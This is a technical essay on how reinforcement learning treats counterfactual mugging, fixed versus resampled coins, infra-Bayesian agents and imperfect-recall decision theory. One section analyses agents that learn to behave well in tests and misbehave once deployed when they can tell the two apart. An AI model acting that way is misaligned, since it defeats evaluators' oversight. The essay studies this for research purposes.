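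Abram Demski replied that an agent might make foolish commitments before it knew enough about the world, and suffer from them forever. Kosoy answered that commitments would have to expire after a finite time. In episodic training, they would expire at the reset that ends each episode. Kosoy also doubted that the counterfactual mugging is a "fair" problem, one that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve. Demski thought the case for updateless choice was strong where the prior is meaningful and the agent's hypotheses include the true environment, and weaker elsewhere.

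Selection over episodes can succeed without the discovery Kosoy thought impossible. An evolutionary search tracks which policy ran in each heads episode, even though the agent's own record doesn't show it. The search only has to detect that policies more likely to pay have higher average returns.

This reply depends on the comparison between policies, so it fails for the sampled-action and value-based learners described above, which never make that comparison unless the training software records Omega's run. It also fails for an agent that learns a model of its environment from its own observations and uses that model to plan. If the model predicts a payout on heads from past frequencies alone, the agent will plan to refuse on tails. When the payouts then stop, the model will predict no payout on heads, and the agent will still plan to refuse.

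Selection also requires variation among policies. If every policy in the search refuses with certainty, Omega never pays out and there is no better policy to select. An agent that does all its learning within one long life undergoes no selection either, and Kosoy's objection applies to it in full.

### Infra-Bayesian learning

Kosoy later claimed to have an answer that does not need precommitment. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, she described infra-Bayesianism, the worst-case framework she had developed with Alex Appel. She said that an infra-Bayesian agent that repeatedly faces a problem such as the mugging will converge to the payoff of the best updateless policy. This holds only if its prior includes a suitable hypothesis and the problem meets a condition she called pseudo-causality.

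The suitable hypothesis places no restriction on what Omega predicts, but it treats a false prediction as impossible. In an early version of the theory, an agent that proved Omega wrong would receive infinite utility. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it can ignore that outcome and consider only the cases in which Omega predicted correctly. A later version replaced the infinite utility with a logical contradiction, which removes the impossible branch from the calculation.

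*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* works through the mugging with payments of $100 and $10,000. It measures outcomes as losses, with 0 for receiving $10,000, about 0.990 for receiving nothing and 1 for losing $100. The agent's objective is to minimize its worst-case loss.

| Agent's policy | Loss if Omega predicted payment | Loss if Omega predicted refusal | Worst case |
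|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.500 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

When the prediction matches the policy, the loss is the average over the two sides of the coin. When it doesn't, the agent's response to the request contradicts the prediction, so only the heads half of the average counts. For a payer whom Omega expected to refuse, the loss is half of 0.990. The agent pays because paying lowers its worst-case loss from 0.990 to 0.500.

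Pseudo-causality requires, roughly, that the outcome does not depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has zero probability. The mugging with a fair coin meets this condition, since Omega asks for money half the time, but a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes does not. Omega fills the second box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the box full, would take that box alone. An agent that would take both never sees a full box, so nothing ever tests the prediction. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* shows that a small chance of Omega filling the box anyway solves this problem, if the agent plays enough episodes.

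The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't observe that Omega responds to a counterfactual. It begins with a hypothesis that rules out false predictions, and a reliable Omega never gives it reason to drop that hypothesis. The designer has to put the hypothesis into the agent's prior, whereas selection over episodes needs only a simulator in which Omega responds to the policy. The agent also maximises its worst case within a hypothesis rather than its average return over the training distribution.

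Aryal and colleagues built the first working version of such an agent for small problems, but did not test it on the counterfactual mugging. Their tests with predictors covered Newcomb's problem, Death in Damascus and a coordination game. In Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one, the agent took only the opaque box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeded 55%, which is the best policy. The agent did not have to learn this policy, because the designers gave it the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy.

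The same agent did learn in a separate test without a predictor. It chose repeatedly between two options, one of which paid off more often but in some worlds carried a small risk of losing 1,000. When only 1% of worlds contained this risk, the agent's caution led to a median regret (shortfall from the best possible choices) of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for an ordinary Bayesian agent with an accurate prior.

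The implementation handles only problems in which the state does not change, so it cannot handle counterfactual mugging, where a coin toss and a request come before the choice. Kosoy's claim that an infra-Bayesian agent would learn to pay therefore still rests on the theory.

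## Coins drawn afresh for each episode and coins fixed before training

A learner that follows the full gradient, including the prediction term that sampled-action methods miss, settles on the policy with the highest average return. In the mugging, that policy pays only if the coin lands heads in enough of the training episodes. If the coin lands the same way in every episode, the other side has no weight in the average, so no prize or loss on that side can affect what the agent learns.

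### Fresh and fixed coins compared

Omega again consults the current policy, and p is the probability that this policy pays when asked. A *fresh coin* is a chance event whose outcome the simulator draws anew for each episode, so both sides come up during training. A *fixed coin* has the same outcome in every training episode.

| Coin in training | Average return | What the agent learns | What happens in training |
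|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh, half heads | 4,950p | Pay | It pays $100 in half the episodes and collects $10,000 in the rest |
| Fixed at tails | −100p | Refuse | It refuses in every episode |
| Fixed at heads | 10,000p | Pay | It collects $10,000 in every episode and never has to pay |

With the coin fixed at tails, paying costs $100 every time and earns nothing. The gradient is therefore −100, however large a prize Omega offers on heads.

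Nesov's postscript to *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a world in which the coin is deterministic and Omega "won't even consider" handing over the prize. An agent of Wei Dai's design would pay there if its programmer had given heads a weight of one half. An agent trained in a simulation of that world would refuse, because heads never occurs in the episodes its training averages over. An updateful agent would refuse too, so someone who sees only the refusal can't tell the two agents apart.

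When the coin is fixed at heads, the agent learns a disposition to pay that earns the prize in every episode. It never actually has to pay, so it would learn the disposition just as readily if Omega's price were $1 million. When a fair coin is flipped for each episode, paying is worth it only up to a price of $10,000. If the price varied during training, an observer could therefore tell the two agents apart by having Omega ask each for $20,000.

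### Timing and resampling

The average return depends only on how often each side comes up across the episodes, not on when the coin was tossed. A coin can therefore count as fixed even if nobody tossed it before training, and as fresh even if it doesn't land while the agent is acting.

Suppose somebody tossed a coin 10,000 times in 1950 and recorded the results, and each training episode uses the next line of the record. About half the lines are heads, so the average return is about 4,950p and the agent learns to pay. For the purposes of training, the coin is therefore drawn afresh for each episode, even though every toss was made decades before the agent meets Omega.

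Suppose the simulator tosses the coin in the middle of each episode, after the agent has met Omega, using a random number generator. The generator is a deterministic program that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same *seed*. If the simulator resets the generator to the same seed at the start of every episode, the toss always comes out the same way, and the coin is fixed. If the simulator sets the seed only once, when training begins, the generator continues through its sequence and the tosses differ between episodes. In both programs, the seed determines every toss before training starts. A programmer can turn a fresh coin into a fixed one by moving the line that sets the seed into the function that resets the episode.

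The bandit agents that Mikulik and colleagues trained show the effect of resampling in an ordinary learning problem. The simulator drew new payout probabilities at the start of each episode and kept them for all 20 steps. Although the draw came before the agents' first action, they still learned to treat the probabilities as unknown. If the same probabilities had applied in every episode, the best policy would have chosen the better option from the first step.

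A commenter under Nesov's post described a lottery in which the winning ticket had existed for weeks before anyone made the relevant choice. A company has printed 100 tickets and sells them at $100 each. One wins $10,000, and only two tickets remain. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Another commenter thought you owed him the money, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. A third pointed out that the case matches the mugging only if Bob would have given you the winnings on the condition that you would have repaid him for a loss.

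With that condition added, Bob's lottery can serve as a training problem. If the same ticket wins in every episode, the coin is fixed when Bob always picks the same ticket and fresh when he picks at random each time. For the coin to be fresh, the outcome that determines the agent's reward has to vary between episodes, but the variation can come from any step that produces that outcome.

Designers can create fixed coins by accident. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado and colleagues examined Atari games that researchers use to compare learning algorithms. In almost all the games, the emulator starts from the same state, and a given sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome. A crude algorithm called the Brute exploits this by following the best sequence it has found so far, occasionally acting at random to find a better one. In the game Asterix, it averaged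 6,909 points, against 3,501 for DQN, a learner based on a neural network. It did worse than DQN in three of the five games compared.

The researchers then had the emulator ignore the agent's choice 25% of the time and repeat the previous action. In Asterix, the Brute's average fell to 308 points, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. Before this change, events that may look random to a human player were fixed coins for any agent that repeated its own actions exactly. The added randomness made many of these events vary between episodes.

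In a deterministic game, a coin can also depend on what the agent does, in which case it is neither drawn afresh for each episode nor fixed before training. Suppose the toss comes out heads if the agent waits three seconds before meeting Omega, and tails otherwise. The best policy is to wait three seconds and be disposed to pay, which earns $10,000 in every episode.

Machado and colleagues also considered starting each episode from one of several saved positions, chosen at random. They noted that the game remains deterministic after that choice, and that methods like the Brute still perform well. A simulator with a short list of seeds has the same limitation. If it picks one of ten seeds for each episode, the weight on heads is the share of those ten that produce heads, and the chance that none of them does is about one in a thousand. With 100 seeds or fewer, one seed that produces heads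 is enough to make paying optimal, because even 1 in 100 exceeds the threshold of 1 in 101. This assumes that the policy receives nothing that identifies the seed.

### Coins that last for a block of episodes

Some coins change during training, but rarely. Suppose the coin alternates between blocks of heads episodes and blocks of tails episodes, all of equal length. After every episode, the learner adds 0.00001 times that episode's gradient to p, keeping p between 0 and 1. The gradient is +10,000 on heads and −100 on tails, so a heads episode raises p by 0.1 and a tails episode lowers it by 0.001.

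Suppose a heads block has just ended with p at 1. A tails block of 100 episodes lowers p to 0.9, and the first heads episode of the next block restores it to 1. A tails block of 10,000 episodes lowers p to zero in the first 1,000, and the agent refuses in the remaining 9,000. In the next heads block, p returns to 1 within ten episodes. In both cases, the coin lands heads in half of all training episodes, so averaging over all of training gives the same prior.

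| Episodes per block | p at the end of a tails block | Average return while learning |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | $4,947 |
| 1,000 | 0 | $4,947 |
| 10,000 | 0 | $4,995 |

A policy that always paid would average $4,950 for any block length. With blocks of 10,000 episodes, the learner earns more than that because its policy changes with the coin. It is disposed to pay during nearly all of each heads block, when Omega checks, and refuses during most of each tails block, when Omega asks. No single value of p would earn $4,995. The trained agent refuses if the designers stop training late in a tails block, and would pay if they stop late in a heads block.

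The effective prior is therefore the mix of outcomes within the span over which the optimiser averages. In this example, a smaller step size lengthens that span. Bringing p from 1 to 0 takes 1/(100 × step size) tails episodes, which is 1,000 at a step size of 0.00001 and 10,000 at 0.000001. At the smaller step size, a block of 1,000 tails episodes would lower p only from 1 to 0.9. The same sequence of tosses can thus act like a fixed coin when the step size is large and like a fresh coin when it is small.

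The order of the episodes matters as well as their number. Suppose 1,500 tails episodes follow 100 heads episodes. Heads makes up about 6% of the total, far above the threshold for paying, but the agent refuses by the end of training. Since p can't rise above 1, at most the first ten heads episodes increase it, and the tails episodes then undo that increase. If the designers instead spread the same 100 heads episodes evenly, with 15 tails episodes after each, p never falls below 0.985 once it has reached 1.

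A neural network usually computes p by passing a score through a logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When p is close to 0 or 1, changing the score barely changes p. A long heads block can therefore push the score so high that a later tails block takes much longer to undo it, and a long tails block can make the disposition to pay just as hard to restore.

Designers can effectively shorten the blocks by running several simulators at once, so that each update usually mixes heads and tails. Suppose 64 simulators each keep their own coin for 10,000 episodes, and the learner averages the gradient over one episode from each before changing p. If only one coin is on heads, the average gradient is (10,000 − 6,300)/64, or about +58, so p still rises. The update would push towards refusing only if all 64 coins were on tails, which almost never happens.

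Blocks arise when something persists through the reset between episodes. The essay *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* predicts that developers will train AI systems on coding work in which several instances of a model share a codebase and each subtask is rewarded separately. If a chance event leaves a fault in the shared code, every later subtask is affected by it until somebody repairs it. For a learner that updates after each subtask, the fault is a coin that keeps its value for a block of episodes.

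In the discussion under IAFF-User-111's post, Christiano compared policy search with updateless choice for independent episodes. Episodes in blocks are not independent, because the last toss is a good guide to the next. But independence is not enough to make an agent pay. If a coin always lands tails, its tosses are trivially independent, since one gives no further information about another, and the agent still refuses to pay.

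### Trials, runs and the unit that training rewards

The relevant span can also be longer than what the designers call an episode. *RL²* (2016) presents a method for *meta-reinforcement learning*, which trains an agent to adapt quickly to new tasks. The method groups episodes into *trials*, and the designers draw a new environment for each trial. The agent's memory carries over between episodes within a trial and resets between trials, and training maximises the trial's total reward. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the network's weights as changing only once per block of episodes on the same task.

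Suppose each trial consists of two muggings that depend on the same coin toss, with a new toss for each trial. If the agent pays whenever Omega asks, and the designers don't discount later rewards, a tails trial returns −$200 and a heads trial +$20,000, for an average of $9,900. The agent learns to pay, even though the second mugging in a trial always has the same outcome as the first. The agent may remember the result of the first mugging, but on tails it can already tell from the request how the coin fell.

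Calling something an episode doesn't settle whether its coin is fresh. *Two concepts of an "episode"* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes the *incentivized episode*, the span after an action over which training directly punishes a model for failing to optimise, from the *intuitive episode*, a natural-seeming unit that designers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. In Carlsmith's example, designers call each day an episode, and an agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Whether training pushes the agent to give up its point depends on the algorithm, not on what the designers call an episode. In the two-mugging trial, each mugging is an intuitive episode, but training rewards the trial as a whole. Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode concerns the later consequences of an action. It doesn't by itself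 cover the $10,000, because when the coin lands heads the agent takes no action and the payment depends on a prediction.

Developers also select among whole training runs. Suppose each run has a coin that keeps its value from the first episode to the last. In a tails run, a learner that follows the gradient ends up refusing. But if the developers try several learning procedures, carry out many runs with each, and keep the procedure with the best average results, their comparison includes both heads runs and tails runs. They are then selecting among learning procedures across runs, just as training selects among policies across episodes.

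Whether this selection favours paying depends on what Omega predicts. In one version, Omega consults the current policy, as before. In the other, it works out what policy the same training procedure would have produced if that run's coin had landed tails. One procedure might follow the gradient within each run, while another always produces an agent that pays. The table gives the return per episode for both procedures in each version, once behaviour has settled.

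| Learning procedure | Tails run | Heads run, Omega consults the current policy | Heads run, Omega considers a tails run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the gradient of its own run | $0 | +$10,000 | $0 |
| Always produces a payer | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$10,000 |

In heads runs, the gradient-following procedure produces agents that would pay, and in tails runs it produces agents that refuse, as the learner did with blocks of 10,000 episodes. The other procedure produces payers even in runs where every episode lands tails. If Omega consults the current policy, the first procedure averages $5,000 and the second $4,950, so developers should keep the first. If Omega instead considers what a tails run would have produced, the first averages zero and the second still averages $4,950, so developers have reason to keep the second.

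The difference arises because the trained network's weights already reflect which side of its coin came up, just as the agent on tails responds after a request that reveals the toss. Selection among procedures reproduces the mugging only if Omega's payout depends on what the procedure does when the coin lands the other way, not just on how the finished network behaves on heads.

Selection at this level may also be too weak to distinguish close alternatives. When Omega consults the current policy, the two procedures differ by only $50 on average, while heads and tails runs differ by about $10,000. If each run has an independent coin, the developers would need about 20,000 runs of each procedure to reduce the standard error of the difference to $50. The $4,950 gap in the other version is easier to detect, because its standard error is about $1,100 with only 20 runs of each procedure.

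### Experiments with an outer layer of selection

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger et al., 2020) shows experimentally that an outer layer of selection can reward behaviour that the inner learner ignores. Agents played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against their own previous move. Defecting earned half a point more than cooperating on the current step, but cooperating raised the next step's reward by a full point. Always cooperating earned 0 per step, and always defecting earned −0.5. The inner learning algorithm counted only the current step's reward.

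Agents trained by this algorithm alone almost always learned to defect. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces weak performers with copies of strong ones. The agents often learned to cooperate when the population was large. Population-based training compared learners whose current rewards depended partly on their own earlier moves, so learners that had cooperated tended to start from a better position.

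A longer time horizon explains only part of the result. Cooperation appeared even when the outer procedure compared the learners after every step. The researchers suggested that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and so benefits from that earlier move when it is scored. When they replaced population-based training with an outer policy-gradient method that maximised total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. This supports their view that both the longer horizon and the correlation between a learner's present policy and the situation it inherits contributed to cooperation.

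The same correlation could mislead an inner learner without any outer selection. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, a value-based method, with no weight on future rewards. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating around 80–90% of the time. Defecting is always better on the current step, but the learner's estimate for cooperating came mostly from steps that followed cooperation, while its estimate for defecting gave more weight to steps that followed defection. One-step episodes therefore did not guarantee that the agent would behave as though each step stood alone.

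The researchers largely removed the effect by moving learners between environments, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation went to the next learner to occupy its place. This brought cooperation close to its usual level in most set-ups, though with ten learners and comparisons after every step, it still occurred up to 20% of the time. The change has the same effect as an Omega that consults a randomly chosen member of the population. The experiment gives evidence about how far selection reaches, but it had no coin, so it does not show whether an outer procedure would teach an agent to pay Omega.

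Carlsmith notes that researchers apply a similar selection when they try several learning algorithms and keep the ones that work best. He expects this pressure to be generally much weaker than gradient descent's. It also works on fewer samples. A laboratory that makes five runs with independent fair coins has a 1 in 32 chance of getting tails in all five, and its comparison would then give heads no weight.

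More runs help only if their coins can differ. If every run takes its coin from the result of the same past election, all of them get the same side, however many runs there are. A coin set by a mathematical fact likewise gives the same side in every possible run.

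## What the policy receives as an observation

A policy has to treat two situations alike if they give it the same input, so its responses can differ only where its input does. The training episodes determine how much weight each outcome has. If the lamp at the robot's junction is broken, the robot can no longer match its choice to the charger's position. If the charger is on the left in 60% of episodes, the robot's best policy is then to go left every time.

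### Varying facts and constant facts

A trained agent can respond to a fact that changes from episode to episode only if its observations carry information about that fact. It doesn't need to observe a fact that is the same in every episode, because training adjusts its weights to suit that fact. For example, a robot whose charger is always on the left learns to go left even if nothing it observes indicates where the charger is.

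| Fact | Varies between episodes | Reaches the policy as input | What the best policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of a fresh coin, which Omega's request reveals | Yes | Yes | Gives weight to both sides, even after the request |
| Size of a prize that Omega doesn't mention | Yes | No | Gives one response, chosen for the average prize |
| Side of a coin fixed at tails | No | Makes no difference | Acts as though tails were certain |

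The prize's row in this table depends on whether Omega states it. Suppose Omega's coin is fair, and the prize on heads is $10,000 in half of all episodes and $50 in the other half. If Omega doesn't mention the prize, the policy has the same payment probability for both prizes, and always paying averages $2,462.50. If Omega states the prize whenever it asks, including when it consults the policy to make a prediction, the best policy pays when the prize is $10,000 and refuses when it is $50, which averages $2,475.

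When the observation includes the prize, the agent appears to update on the prize but not on the coin. This is because its return in games with a $50 prize doesn't depend on what it would do for a $10,000 prize, but its return when the coin lands heads does depend on how it responds to tails.

Updatelessness can affect a policy's behaviour only with respect to facts that vary and that the policy receives as input. If Omega doesn't mention the prize, the agent has learned nothing about it that it could set aside. The agent also has no heads outcome to take into account if the coin is fixed at tails.

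Hiding a constant fact from the agent doesn't change what it learns to do. Suppose the designers think their agent refuses because it knows the coin always lands tails, so they delete every mention of the coin from the request. The agent will still learn to refuse, because its rewards are unchanged.

### Telling a simulation from a real request

Input also matters when Omega predicts by running the policy. Suppose Omega does this on heads, but the simulated request lacks the date that appears on a real one. The policy can then have separate payment probabilities, s for a simulated request and r for a real one. With a fair coin, the average return is

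5,000s − 50r.

The best policy pays in simulation and refuses in reality, which earns $5,000 on average. A policy that pays in both cases earns $4,950 on average. If the policy receives the same observation in both cases, its probability of paying is the same in both (s = r), and paying is best. An agent therefore learns to pay a simulating Omega on tails only if it can't reliably distinguish the simulation from reality.

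The simulated requests don't have to match the real ones exactly. Suppose some version of the request appears in a share a of simulations and a share b of real requests. Paying in response to it adds 5,000a − 50b to the average return, so the best policy pays unless that version is more than 100 times as common in reality as in simulation. If every real request has a date but only 2% of simulated ones do, a dated request is 50 times as common in reality, and the agent should still pay. If only 0.5% of simulated requests have a date, the ratio is 200 and the agent should refuse. This assumes that the learner credits simulated answers, which a sampled-action learner does only when the software records them.

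Designers can provide such a cue by accident. Suppose a simulator chooses among 100 seeds, half of which produce heads, and the policy's input includes the seed's number. If Omega leaves the number unchanged when it consults the policy on heads, the policy can learn to pay for the 50 heads seeds and refuse for the 50 tails seeds. If Omega replaces the number with that of a randomly chosen tails seed, always paying is best again. An agent's memory can provide the same cue if it survives the reset. For example, it could hold the recent results of a coin that keeps the same side up for a block of episodes.

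Omega may also predict without running a simulation, by reading the agent's response to a real request directly from the weights. The value of s is then irrelevant, and the average return is 4,950r. Cooper and colleagues mention a related prisoner's dilemma between twins who wear shoes of different colours. If the shoes make each twin sure that it isn't the other, causal reasoning leads both to defect, even though their choices still depend on each other. To handle such cases, Cooper and colleagues let an agent give some probability to being anything whose behaviour depends on its policy, even if the two don't share an observation.

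The same difficulty arises when people test AI systems before deploying them. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that a test works only if the agent can't tell it from deployment and doesn't remember whether it has already been tested. They give the example of Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected emissions tests.

One of their test problems has an agent that receives 10 for misbehaving once deployed and 1 for behaving well. The tester runs up to two tests, and decides before each one, with probability 4/5, whether to go ahead or deploy the agent immediately. If the agent misbehaves in a test, it receives nothing and the problem ends. Let g be the probability that an agent without memory behaves well whenever it acts. On this description, its average return is

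(10 − 9g)(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²).

The first factor is what it expects to receive once deployed, and the second is the probability that it gets that far.

| What the agent can tell | Best policy | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Behave well about 55% of the time | 2.43 |
| How many tests it has passed | Behave well until it has passed two tests, then misbehave | 6.76 |
| Whether it is in a test | Behave well in tests and misbehave in deployment | 10 |

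An agent that keeps count can infer after two tests that no more are coming, so it doesn't need to recognise deployment from its surroundings.

### Beliefs of an agent without memory

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proved a general result about agents that can't tell where they are. Her agents have no memory, so a policy depends only on the current observation. The environment moves from state to state according to the agent's actions, until it reaches a final state with some value. The counterfactual mugging fits this description if Omega simulates the agent, because the simulation is then one state and the real request is another.

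Suppose the agent follows policy π. Let N(s) be the expected number of times that it visits state s, and let Q(s, a) be the expected final value if it takes action a in s on this one occasion and follows π at every other time. On making an observation o, a causal agent can weight each state that produces o by N(s), and prefer the action with the largest value of

Σ N(s) · Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over those states. This weighting is the self-indication assumption, another name for the generalised thirding that makes a causal agent endorse the best policy in the robot's problem with two identical junctions.

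Taylor proved that any policy that is optimal ex ante passes this causal test, because every action it takes after an observation has the largest sum. The proof considers a very small change to the policy. Suppose that after observing o, the agent shifts a small probability ε from action b to action a. The average return changes by approximately

ε · Σ N(s) · [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].

If a has a larger sum than b, this change raises the average return, so the original policy was not the best. The converse doesn't hold, because a policy that no small change can improve may still have a lower average return than a very different policy.

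In the mugging with a fair coin, these weights again make paying worth half of 10,000 minus half of 100. Neither the weights nor the payoffs depend on what the agent does at other times, so paying is the only policy that passes the causal test. The causal and updateless agents therefore both pay.

They can disagree if Omega is more cautious. Suppose that on heads it runs the policy twice, and hands over the $10,000 only if both runs pay. The average return is now

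5,000p² − 50p.

The best policy is still to pay every time, for an expected $4,950. But an agent that always refuses also passes the causal test. If it is in one of the simulations, it expects the other run to refuse, so paying there gains nothing, and if it is facing the real Omega, paying loses $100. Because of Omega's second run, a learner that follows the full gradient will learn to pay if its probability of paying, p, starts above 0.5%, and to refuse if p starts below that.

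The same trap appears in a version of the forgetful robot's problem with a driver on a road with two identical exits. The driver receives 1 for taking the first exit, 0 for taking the second and 2 for driving past both. If it drives on with probability c at each exit, its average return is

(1 − c) · 1 + c(1 − c) · 0 + c² · 2 = 1 − c + 2c².

| Probability of driving on | Average return | Passes the causal test |
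|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1/4 | 0.875 | Yes |
| 1/2 | 1 | No |
| 1 | 2 | Yes |

A driver that always exits is certain to be at the first exit, because it never reaches the second. If it drove on just this once, it would expect to leave at the second exit and receive 0, so it prefers to leave now and receive 1. It would receive 2 by driving past both exits, but only if it changed its action at both together.

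The worst policy also passes the causal test. A driver that drives on a quarter of the time is at the first exit with probability 0.8 whenever it has to choose. Exiting is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and driving on is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.8, so the driver has no reason to prefer either. A learner is unlikely to stay at this policy, since any small change to it raises the return. The gradient leads to always exiting if the probability of driving on is below a quarter, and to never exiting if it is above.

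An updateless agent compares whole policies and drives past both exits. A causal agent with Taylor's beliefs can explain why it follows that policy, but it could explain always exiting equally well, so her result doesn't give a causal agent a way to find the best policy.

Gradient training has the same limitation. For an agent without memory, the causal agent's sum is also the slope of the average return for each action, so a learner that counts every run of the policy shifts towards the actions the causal agent prefers. When the average return has several peaks, the starting policy can determine which one the learner reaches.

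### Where self-locating beliefs fail

To illustrate their extension to predictors that don't run copies of the agent, Cooper and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and a defection either time counts against Dorothea. Each time, Theodora behaves as though she had simulated Dorothea three times, followed the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise done the opposite. Dorothea therefore assigns probability 6/7 to being in one of the six simulations.

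Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Three policies pass the causal test and, as with the driver, they include both the best policy and the worst. Always defecting earns about 2.08 on average, cooperating about 36% of the time earns 1.68, and cooperating about 88% of the time earns 2.19.

The positive results depend on how the predictor responds to small changes in the policy. If its response is a polynomial of a suitable form, the agent can treat the predictor as running some number of simulations. If the response is smooth but not of that form, the agent can use a set of simulations that matches the predictor's response to small changes in the current policy.

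Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable theory of belief always works when the response jumps. Their proof relies on two requirements. First, if an exact copy of the agent has a positive probability of existing, the agent must give some probability to being that copy, and must expect its own choice to make the copy more likely to choose the same way. Second, the agent must give no probability to being in a situation that cannot occur under its policy.

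A variant of the mugging shows how a jump in the payoff causes trouble. Suppose Omega reads p, the agent's probability of paying, from its weights and, on heads, pays the full $10,000 if p is at least one half and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to pay exactly half the time, which averages $4,975. A causal agent will randomise only if paying and refusing have equal value, so it must assign just enough probability to being Omega's prediction that the possible prize balances the $100 it would lose as the real agent. If the prize were $20,000, the best policy would be the same, but the agent would need a different probability. Self-locating beliefs, as Cooper and colleagues define them, can't depend on the payoffs, so the agent would need one set of beliefs that works for both prizes, and none does.

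A learner that follows the gradient also fails against this Omega. The slope of the average return is −50 everywhere except at the jump, so a learner that starts by paying 80% of the time reduces p, loses the prize when it passes one half, and continues down to zero. A search that scores whole policies could stop near one half, because policies just below that point earn about $5,000 less.

Cooper and colleagues also assume that the agent's copies randomise independently, and show that they can't drop this assumption either. Software can easily violate it. If the cautious Omega's two runs use the same random number, they always produce the same choice, and the average return becomes 4,950p instead of 5,000p² − 50p. A learner that follows the full gradient then learns to pay from any starting point, because p = 0 is no longer a local maximum.

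### Searching for the best policy without memory

The causal test is so permissive because it checks only small changes. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) proves that a policy passes the test exactly when it is a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker point of the average return, meaning that it satisfies the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. Gradient methods search for such points.

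Finding the best policy is much harder. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the task is NP-hard for forgetful agents, so no fast algorithm works in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. This is true even if the agent has only one observation and acts at most three times. The task is hard because the average return can be almost any polynomial in the action probabilities, with many separate peaks. If the agent has perfect memory, an algorithm can find the best policy in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

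In the 2026 benchmark, Tewolde and colleagues tested how well algorithms perform in practice on three types of generated problems, 61 in all. Some involved tests that the agent couldn't tell from deployment. In others, the agent searched a network for suitable candidates but had to forget anyone it found unsuitable, as privacy rules might require. The rest had random structures and payoffs. The largest problem in their main comparison had about 23 million decision points and outcomes.

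Most of the algorithms were first-order methods, which use only the slope of the return. They included ordinary gradient descent, an adaptive version called AMSGrad, and regret matching, which comes from game-playing programs. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current policy. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. The comparison also included Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the global optimum.

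| Algorithm | Problems on which it converged | Problems on which it achieved the best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching with negative totals reset to zero | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Local optima caused Tewolde and colleagues less trouble than the theory permits. In their main comparison, the first-order methods reached the best possible value on every problem where Gurobi finished and so established that value. They also all agreed on every problem involving simulated tests. But on one random problem, Gurobi had found a policy with a value of 0.69 when its time ran out, while the first-order methods reached at most 0.65. Tewolde and colleagues also constructed a problem in which all their gradient and regret-matching methods end at a policy arbitrarily worse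 than the best.

These algorithms had a complete description of each problem and could calculate exact gradients, including the effect of every simulated run. The benchmark therefore tests the search for a good policy, but it doesn't test whether ordinary reinforcement learning would give the right credit to predictions. Tewolde and colleagues leave reinforcement learning on larger problems to future work.

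### Training agents on mini-episodes

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues withheld information from an agent to shape what it learned. They wanted the agent to work effectively without preferring an earlier or later shutdown. They grouped short runs, called mini-episodes, into a *meta-episode*, and reduced the reward for run lengths the agent had already chosen often in the same meta-episode. The agent couldn't tell one mini-episode from another.

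A simplified case has two mini-episodes, each either short or long. Each mini-episode gives a reward of 1, except that the second gives 0.9 if it has the same length as the first.

| Policy | First mini-episode | Second mini-episode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one length, then the other | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Choose each length at random with probability one half | 1 | 0.95 on average | 1.95 |
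| Always choose the same length | 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

An agent that remembers its first choice can alternate. An agent that doesn't remember can also alternate if its input shows whether this is the first or second mini-episode, since it can then learn to choose short first and long second. Without either kind of information, the policy must use the same probabilities both times. If it chooses long with probability x, the chance of a repeat is x² + (1 − x)², which is smallest when x is one half. Such an agent can therefore do better by randomising, although an agent with perfect memory in an ordinary decision problem never needs to.

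The actual reward for a coin is slightly more complicated. If a coin has value c, the agent receives

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m.

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is the number of earlier mini-episodes in the meta-episode with the same length, i is the current mini-episode's position, and k is the number of available lengths. Dividing by m, the largest coin total available for the chosen length, makes the lengths equally rewarding apart from repetition. The term (i − 1)/k is the number of times each length would have occurred so far if the agent had chosen them all equally often.

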